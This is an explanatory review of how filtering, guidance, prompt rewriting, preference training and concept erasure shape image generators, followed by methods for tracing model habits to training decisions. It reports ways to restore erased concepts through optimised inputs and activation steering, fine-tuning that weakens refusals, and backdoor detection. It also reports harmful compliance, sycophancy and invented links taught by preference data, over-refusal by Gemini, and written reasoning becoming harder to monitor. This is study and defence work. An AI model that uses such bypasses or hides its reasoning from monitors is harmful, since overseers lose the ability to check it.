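In 2022, OpenAI wanted to stop its image generator DALL·E 2 from producing graphic violence and sexual images, so it trained classifiers to find such pictures and removed them from the training data. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a test of these filters in which OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit content. But for the prompt "a ceo", it produced almost exclusively men, while the unfiltered copy also produced more men than women but by a smaller margin.

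The filters used only the pictures, but the captions showed the side effect. Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased.

To correct this, OpenAI gave more weight to some of the remaining pictures. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and multiplied the picture's training loss by

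$$\text{weight}(x) = \frac{p(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{p(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the picture's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it counts as if it appeared four times. Pictures that resemble the removed ones therefore stand in for them. With these weights, the frequencies of both words were within about 1% of their original levels. After fine-tuning with the weights, the filtered model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples.

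Caption counts are only a proxy for what a model draws, and OpenAI published no counts of the men and women in its generated pictures. OpenAI also intended the correction only to restore the balance of the original data, which already favoured men for this prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that a simpler remedy, using less selective filters, enlarged the next model's training data and reduced the bias against generating women.

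OpenAI also removed near-duplicates from DALL·E 2's training data, because earlier models sometimes copied training pictures. A test with 50,000 prompts from the training data had produced a few hundred copies, nearly all simple graphics with many near-duplicates. Removing the duplicates shrank the dataset by almost a quarter. A model trained on the smaller dataset produced no copies in the same test, and human raters slightly preferred its pictures to those from a model trained on the full dataset.

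### Guidance strength

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced a setting that trades variety for quality. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the software combines the predictions:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{cond}} - \epsilon_{\text{uncond}})$$

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the software uses the prediction with the prompt unchanged. Larger values exaggerate the difference that the prompt makes. If the network predicts 0.20 for one number in the picture without the prompt and 0.30 with it, then w = 7.5 gives 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. (Some papers use a different convention. *I²G* (2025) writes the multiplier as 1 + w, so a strength of 6.5 there equals 7.5 here.)

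The loss of variety follows from what the predictions represent. Subtracting the predicted noise moves a picture towards more probable ones, so exaggerating the prompt's effect on the noise roughly amounts to exaggerating its effect on the probabilities:

$$p_w(x \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(x) \left[\frac{p(x \mid \text{prompt})}{p(x)}\right]^w$$

This has the same form as the preference training solution, with w as the tilt strength and the log of the bracketed ratio as the reward.

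In an invented example, men make up 50% of the people in a model's pictures overall but 60% for the prompt "a ceo". The ratio of the second share to the first is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for men and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for women. At a guidance strength of w = 3, men make up 1.2³/(1.2³ + 0.8³), or 77%, of the chief executives, and at w = 7.5 they make up 95%. If filtering raised men's share for the prompt before guidance from 60% to 70%, their share at w = 3 would rise from 77% to 93%. Guidance may therefore have helped turn a modest change in OpenAI's data into a nearly all-male set of pictures, although the company does not report the strength it used.

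Measurements match the general prediction. In *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026), raising the guidance strength w from 3.5 to 7.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, lowered two measures of variety. Choosing the starting noise more carefully increased variety at every strength, so the model's weights could still produce a wider range of pictures.

Guidance can also push pictures away from a concept. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that subtracts an extra term for unsafe content. A weak push leaves some of that content, while a strong one also suppresses harmless features and makes the picture worse.

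### Hidden changes to the prompt

In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024) gives two reasons in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but had not allowed for requests where a range would be wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. Over time, the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts.

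The case is a common example of hidden prompt rewriting, in which software adds words to a request before the image generator receives it. However, Raghavan mentions only "tuning", which could mean changing the weights, the instructions or both. A rule that adds variety to every prompt about people would produce this failure, but so would fine-tuning on varied pictures without examples where variety is wrong. Researchers would have to run the same weights with and without rewriting to separate the two explanations.

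In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised better launch processes and more testing. Google has since documented a prompt rewriter for developers using Imagen, its family of image generators. According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, a language model adds detail to prompts by default in several versions of Imagen 3 and 4. Developers can turn the rewriter off. If they leave it on, they receive the rewritten text only if the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. Google Cloud also warns that rewriting complex prompts can give poor results in one fast version of Imagen.

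The system prompt can have a similar influence in systems that use a language model to interpret the user's prompt. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four such systems with four that use simpler text encoders. Those with a language model followed prompts more closely but produced more skewed mixes of gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The two groups differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone does not identify the cause.

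A better test changed only the system prompt. When Park and colleagues removed it, the internal representations of neutral prompts such as "A botanist" were less strongly associated with gender. They then had the language model write a new system prompt for each request, with instructions to vary only what the user had left open. On neutral prompts, this reduced the similarity between one system's pictures from 0.871 to 0.744, while removing the system prompt reduced it to 0.836. The system's score for following prompts hardly changed (0.785 against 0.784).

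This approach addresses the fault Raghavan describes, because it keeps any characteristic the user specifies. But all the test prompts were based on occupations, so the result does not show whether the approach would handle historical requests correctly.

### Training on preferences

Preference training can narrow an image generator's range, just as it can a language model's. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX to score highly on HPS-v2.1, a reward model based on human rankings of pictures, then tested it on prompts that ask for varied faces, styles, layouts and lighting. The table shows the results for one training method, Flow-GRPO. In a second run, the reward also included CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

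| Training | HPS-v2.1 score | Range of styles | Range of photographic tones | Accuracy in following prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.663 |
| HPS-v2.1 reward | 0.367 | 0.044 | 0.168 | 0.517 |
| HPS-v2.1 and CLIP rewards | 0.343 | 0.133 | 0.316 | 0.636 |

Training on the first reward alone cut the range of styles by about three quarters, even though the prompts asked for different styles. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward model giving higher scores to smooth, glossy pictures. Adding the second reward preserved much more variety and accuracy. The size of the loss also depends on the penalty for change, which developers have to tune, so it could differ in another run. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tracked variety during training and found that direct preference optimisation (DPO) has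 a similar effect.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, traced a bias towards attractive faces from raters to generated pictures. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, all presented as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, participants tended to favour the face they found more attractive. This happened whether they were told to rank by image quality or by taste, though the effect was weaker for quality. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so the rankings may have influenced those ratings.

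Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and scored the results with five reward models. In four of them, attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score, at 0.49 to 0.68. The correlation was 0.30 in the fifth, whose raters' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. When the researchers fine-tuned two image generators with such rewards, the generated faces became more attractive, younger and more often female.

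A reward can have similar effects without any training. Mannering and colleagues gave one generator the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted only the starting noise to raise the HPS-v2.1 score. Predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, contrary to the prompt. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used the same technique with prompts that did not mention race. With two of the reward models, a classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures that had shown Black people before the adjustment as showing White people afterwards.

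### Removing a concept from the weights

Retraining an image generator without certain pictures is expensive, so researchers have developed ways to remove a concept, such as nudity or an artist's style, from a trained model. If an edited model no longer draws cats on request, it may have lost the ability to draw them, or it may only have stopped connecting the word "cat" with pictures of cats.

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested for this difference in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) by searching for inputs that would bring back a removed concept. They removed ten kinds of object and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often, in per cent, a classifier recognised the requested concept for four of their seven methods.

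| Method | Removed concept, ordinary prompt | Removed concept, optimised input | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE (edits the layers that link prompt and picture) | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD-u (fine-tunes the model to avoid the concept) | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| STEREO (also trains against adversarial prompts) | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent (makes the concept less probable) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

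All four methods look successful with ordinary prompts. UCE mostly blocked the usual route to the concept. Gradient ascent removed the concept much more thoroughly but did more damage to unrelated concepts.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tried to restore erased concepts by changing activations instead of inputs. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that responded less to a concept after its removal. They then built a direction from the original model's values for 30 of those features and added it to the edited model's activations. A detector found the concept again in 40 of the 67 combinations of concept and removal method they could test. It did so in 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for styles, characters and logos.

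The total of 40 is generous because it counts a case as a success if either of two versions of the procedure worked on the same test scenes. Separately, the versions succeeded in 22 and 37 cases. For cats removed with UCE, the detector's success rate fell from 76% in the original test to 15% (7 of 48) in a new test with the procedure fixed in advance. Some apparent successes showed cat fur but no cat. The added directions also came from the original model, so they may have supplied information that the edited model had lost.

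Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, found that removed concepts can also return when users fine-tune a model for other purposes. During such fine-tuning, some attention heads stay close to their original state or drift back towards it. The researchers' remedy is to leave those heads alone and edit other parts of the network.

### How the evidence compares with that for text

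Among these design choices, the effect of rewards carries over most clearly to image generators. In both kinds of model, optimising for a reward favours outputs that the reward model scores highly, and can reduce variety. How raters' preferences affect outputs is better documented for attractive faces than for sycophancy, where studies disagree about whether raters prefer agreement at all. However, Mannering and colleagues used different faces and models to measure each step, so they did not follow one set of ratings through to a finished generator.

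The difference between missing and suppressed knowledge also seems to apply to image generators. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken both a language model's refusals and an image generator's concept removal, probably because much of the ability remains in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues tested the difference directly in language models. Researchers could do the same for image generators by training one without a concept, editing the same concept out of another, and fine-tuning both on pictures of it.

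Guidance has no direct equivalent in an ordinary chatbot. Ho and Salimans compare it to sampling at a low temperature, but temperature does not strengthen the prompt's influence in the same way. Some experimental language models generate text by diffusion, and *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the guidance formula to them.

The experiments on emergent misalignment, inoculation prompting and the instruction hierarchy all used language models. These effects involve playing a character or ranking instructions, and a network that only predicts noise has no obvious equivalent of either. An image system that uses a language model to interpret prompts could still acquire such behaviour from that model, just as the model's system prompt can introduce assumptions about gender.

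## How can a behaviour be traced to the decision that caused it?

Developers and auditors usually start with a model's odd behaviour and have to work out which of many design decisions caused it. They can narrow the search by first undoing the decisions that take the least effort to reverse, then working backwards through training. Several tools can help identify a likely cause, but the strongest test is still to retrain the model with only that decision changed.

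### Working backwards from the product

The first step is to remove the deployment filters and the system prompt, which takes minutes. If the behaviour remains, it comes from the weights. The next step is then to compare checkpoints from successive training stages to see which stage introduced it. The third step is to search that stage's data and rewards for anything that would favour the behaviour, as OpenAI did when it linked the goblins to a reward for playfulness. The last step is to repeat the stage without the suspected cause.

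Suppose an assistant puts tables in 30% of its answers (the figures are invented). Without the system prompt, the rate is 24% for the final model and 6% for the checkpoint from before DPO. DPO added 18 percentage points and the system prompt another 6. Those 6 points depend on both the prompt and the weights, since the same prompt might have had no effect on the earlier checkpoint. If the preferred responses in the DPO data contain more tables than the rejected ones, the developer can balance the two and run DPO again. A new rate near 6% without the prompt would confirm that this imbalance caused the increase from DPO. A rate of 15% would mean that something else in DPO caused half of that increase.

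Tracing a rare behaviour requires many samples at every step. If a behaviour appears in 0.1% of responses, a test of 1,000 responses will miss it 37% of the time.

Barez and colleagues call the last step a forked-run experiment. Researchers continue training from one checkpoint several times and vary a single factor, so they do not have to repeat the earlier stages. Each branch still needs several random seeds. The choice of checkpoint also matters, because a fork from a late checkpoint would miss causes that act only early in training. Some experiments have found, for example, that poor data causes permanent deficits early in training but not later.

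How far an outsider can get depends on what the developer has released.

| Step | Paid interface only | Open weights | Open weights, data and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the filters | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the system prompt | Often, through the developer interface | Yes | Yes |
| Compare training stages | No, only released versions | Only stages with released weights | Yes |
| Search the data and rewards | No | No | Yes, if the release includes the rewards |
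| Retrain with one change | Only by fine-tuning the finished model, where the company allows it | Only by training the released weights further | Yes, given enough computing power |

Anyone can also ask the model why it behaved as it did. But models often give plausible explanations that do not match their internal computation, and rewording the question can produce a contradictory answer. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that special training makes these explanations more accurate, but still recommend treating them as hypotheses to test by other means.

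### Comparing what two models write

Model diffing is useful for comparing two checkpoints when the developer doesn't already know what to look for. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that need only the models' responses. They gave each pair of models the same 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

In the first method, a language model reads each pair of responses and describes how they differ. Software groups similar descriptions, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". The second method runs the responses through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find features that are active more often on one model's responses than on the other's.

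Kempf and colleagues then tested every hypothesis on 500 new prompts. The frequency f is the share of response pairs to which a hypothesis applies, and the accuracy a is how often it then points to the right model. Earlier work had combined the two into one score, which amounts to

$$\text{score} = f a - f(1 - a) = f(2a - 1)$$

A hypothesis that applies to 3.4% of pairs and is always right scores 0.034, the same as one that applies to every pair and is right 51.7% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

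The language-model method and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) method did about equally well on frequency, accuracy and how interesting their hypotheses were, but the language-model method produced more general hypotheses. When applied to a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the language-model method reported unethical or dangerous advice, while the SAE method reported more connecting words in sentences that encouraged harm. Only the language-model method detected that fine-tuning had cut the average response from 496 tokens to 68.

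Both methods also found undocumented changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that the share of responses with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. An outsider can therefore detect such a change through a paid interface, but these results do not show which training decision caused it.

Neither method found the trained assumption in a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. They found only side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. The model never stated its assumption in response to the 1,000 prompts, so neither method could find it in the text. Prompts about the user's life or an examination of the model's activations might have exposed it. The SAE in this comparison read only the finished text, so the result is not evidence that access to a model's own activations is useless.

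### Comparing activations

With open weights, researchers can compare the activations of two versions directly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a simple way to do this. Researchers run both versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and average the difference at each of the first five token positions j:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{mean}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

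The researchers find the words that this average difference makes most likely. They also add a multiple of it to the activations while the model answers ordinary prompts. For one model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When the researchers steered that model with the average difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk to increase returns.

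The study covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent that saw these results did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models. It did over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

The likely reason is overfitting. When every training example concerns investment, the model can reduce its loss by always favouring investment, even at the start of an unrelated web page. Removing this constant bias made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the bias. According to the study, narrow fine-tuning may therefore be a poor guide to broader training, such as turning a base model into a chat assistant. Developers may find it harder to trace a habit that comes from a full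 post-training run.

SAE-based comparisons can find more specific changes, but they produce false positives. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents an existing property, which makes an old feature look new. One remedy that Barez and colleagues describe is to retrain the SAE in steps, changing the model and the data separately. A feature that appears only when the fine-tuned model processes the fine-tuning data is more likely to come from the fine-tuning.

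A trained dictionary may not be necessary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models with backdoors, emergent misalignment or traits from subliminal learning. The neurons behind these behaviours largely kept the functions they had learned in pretraining.

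### Finding the training examples responsible

Once a comparison has identified the training stage, data attribution can help to find the examples that contributed to the behaviour. The simplest kind searches for matching text. OLMoTrace, a tool for the open Olmo models, finds the longest passages in a response that appear word for word in trillions of tokens of training data. This works well for memorised facts but is less helpful for a translation or a chain of reasoning, because a matching phrase does not show how the model combined what it had learned.

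An influence estimate instead predicts how a response would change if one training example had counted for slightly more. TracIn, one such method, applies the gradient rule from supervised fine-tuning at a series of saved checkpoints and adds up the results:

$$\text{influence} = \sum_t \eta_t\ \nabla L(\text{response}) \cdot \nabla L(\text{example})$$

Here L is the loss, η_t is the learning rate at checkpoint t, and both gradients use the weights at that checkpoint. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradients at one checkpoint are (2, −1) for the response and (3, 1) for the example, and the learning rate is 0.01. Their dot product is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, so this checkpoint contributes 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. A positive total means training on the example made the response more probable.

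Influence functions estimate what weights a model would have ended up with if a training example had counted for more. This requires inverting a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss. For a model with 8 billion weights, the full matrix would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations.

Barez and colleagues show that such a method can find influential examples that a text search would miss. When a model translated a passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese, the influential examples included a bilingual text about a singer's career. That text shares no wording with the translation, but it could plausibly have given the model practice in translating.

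These estimates have serious limits. Approximation errors build up over training, two runs on the same data can give different results, and the calculations are hard to scale to the largest models. The method also estimates the effect of small changes to one example, while most behaviours come from many. Removing the most influential examples may achieve little if others have the same effect. It can also make the problem worse. In one experiment, deleting some people's personal information increased the model's memorisation of the information that remained. It is more direct to train many models on random subsets of the data and see which examples matter, but that takes far too much computation for a large model.

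Some newer methods trace the origins of a concept rather than of a single response, similar to how Vetter and colleagues ranked web documents by the persona features they activated.

### What a preference dataset teaches

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined a preference dataset before training on it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the SFT portion of Dolci, the open data behind Olmo 3's post-training. They then trained an SAE on that model and applied it to the preferred and rejected responses in Dolci's DPO portion. They reasoned that the features that most consistently separate preferred from rejected responses should predict what DPO will teach.

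They first grouped features that tend to be active together, since a single SAE feature is often too narrow to describe a behaviour. They also grouped the response pairs by subject, ignoring which response the label preferred. For each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the preferred response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. If u is the average of these values over a group of features, the score for a subject is

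$$\Delta = \text{mean}(u \mid \text{pairs on this subject}) - \text{mean}(u \mid \text{all other pairs})$$

If refusal features average −0.30 for pairs about dangerous requests and +0.05 elsewhere, Δ is −0.35, so the labels favour compliance on this subject. Subtracting the average elsewhere matters because preferred responses may be longer and activate more features of every kind. Bhalla and colleagues also kept only results that had the same direction in both halves of the data.

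This gives a broad view of the dataset. A second version of the method starts from particular kinds of prompt and looks for features that become more common in the preferred responses to them. It can find habits that affect only about 0.1% of the data.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO and compared the model's responses before and after. The broad method accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed, and the prompt-based method for 58%. These are strong results, although the researchers used the same SAE to predict and measure the changes, and took the test prompts from Dolci itself.

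Most worryingly, many of the preferred responses complied with unsafe requests. As one would expect, models from both the Llama and Olmo families refused fewer harmful requests after DPO than before. They also refused fewer harmless ones, so DPO seems to have made them less likely to refuse in general. The prompt-based method found four rarer behaviours that increased after DPO: flattering users who propose speculative physics theories, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question comes from, and adding links, almost always invented, to answers on sensitive topics.

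### Four ways to change the lesson

Bhalla and colleagues then tried to stop DPO from teaching such habits. They treat the reward as a sum of terms for separate concepts, so that the exponential solution becomes

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_0(y \mid x) + \beta \sum_i \log c_i(x, y) + K(x)$$

where c_i measures how strongly a response expresses concept i, and K(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. As before, β is the tilt strength. Bhalla and colleagues use β for its inverse, the weight of the penalty for change, so their version of the formula has 1/β in its place. Cancelling one term of the sum should remove the incentive to learn that concept and leave the others alone.

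They tried to do this with data filtering (of tokens or whole examples), inoculation prompting, activation steering and reward shaping. For steering, they added the concept's direction to the model's activations during training, which reduces the training pressure to learn the concept. For reward shaping, they subtracted a multiple of the concept's score from the reward, like the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues proposed.

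The table shows how well these interventions worked.

| Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Five planted traits, including goblin talk, formality and overconfidence | All four methods could reduce them, but token filtering was less reliable for traits spread through a whole response |
| Bold text, emojis, tables, dashes and horizontal rules | Token filtering and reward shaping worked best |
| Complying with harmful requests | Reward shaping was the most consistent; inoculation prompting brought no consistent improvement |
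| Invented links on sensitive topics | The best method clearly reduced them |
| Physics flattery, questionable fan fiction and recognising benchmarks | The best methods reduced them on average, but not by a statistically significant amount |
| Playfulness, which the researchers wanted to increase | Reward shaping increased it, at some cost to general ability |

The formula assumes that the concepts are independent, and the failures mostly occurred where they are not. Targeting one kind of formatting usually also reduced the others, probably because the tools had picked up a general style. Individual SAE features were more selective but had less effect on the target.

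When Bhalla and colleagues applied steering to the preferred responses to strengthen refusals, it weakened the refusal direction instead, perhaps because training compensated for the intervention. Steering worked better on the rejected responses, some of which were refusals. Reward shaping was more reliable, which may be because it does not force the change through a particular layer.

Failed fixes also help trace a behaviour to its cause. Filtering fan fiction out of the DPO data did not stop the habit from growing, and a search of the SFT data then found a much larger group of similar examples. The model was already highly sycophantic before DPO, which changed this only slightly. Even a very strong penalty during DPO only returned sycophancy to about its pre-DPO level, while general ability began to fall. A developer would need to change an earlier training stage to fix these habits.

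### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

Researchers usually test tracing tools on models with a planted behaviour, because they then know the right answer. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by planting the same behaviours in different ways. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations.

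Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods on two models with about a billion weights each. Most of the methods added the quirk to a finished model, as earlier studies had done. The most realistic one put it in the preference data for Olmo 2's original DPO stage. They also trained other models to imitate the responses of the models with quirks. They adjusted training so that the different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often in the models' answers, since a stronger quirk would be easier to detect.

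Four tools for reading activations gave very different results depending on how the researchers had trained the model. The versions with the quirk in the original DPO data were often harder to interpret than the others, and those trained by imitation were generally much harder. No simple ranking of training methods held across all the quirks, models and tools. Sparse autoencoders produced too little useful signal to include in the main results.

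This weakens the case for several of the tools above. The readable traces, the neuron comparisons and part of the test by Kempf and colleagues all involved narrowly fine-tuned models. A high success rate on such models shows that a tool can work, but not how often it would find the cause of a habit in a commercial assistant. The result for imitation is especially relevant because developers often train on text that other models wrote. But the models were tiny, and even the realistic version contained a deliberately planted quirk.

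The objection applies less to the main findings about Dolci, since nobody planted the unsafe answers or the physics flattery there.

### From full explanation to practical diagnosis

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help to solve directly. Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). It had long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts interact, but it now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour.

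Lindsey gives two main reasons. First, Anthropic's models have been involved in serious incidents, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators need to know why a model acted as it did. Second, newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less than it used to. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

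In a November 2026 survey of interpretability, Barez and colleagues report substantial progress in extracting features, finding circuits and changing behaviour through targeted interventions. But they judge that current methods leave many behaviours partly unexplained, often fail on unfamiliar inputs and are hard to apply to the largest models. They also consider it largely untested whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, and argue that researchers should test this by checking whether simpler methods could do the same job. Kempf and colleagues made one such comparison, and the simpler method did about as well.
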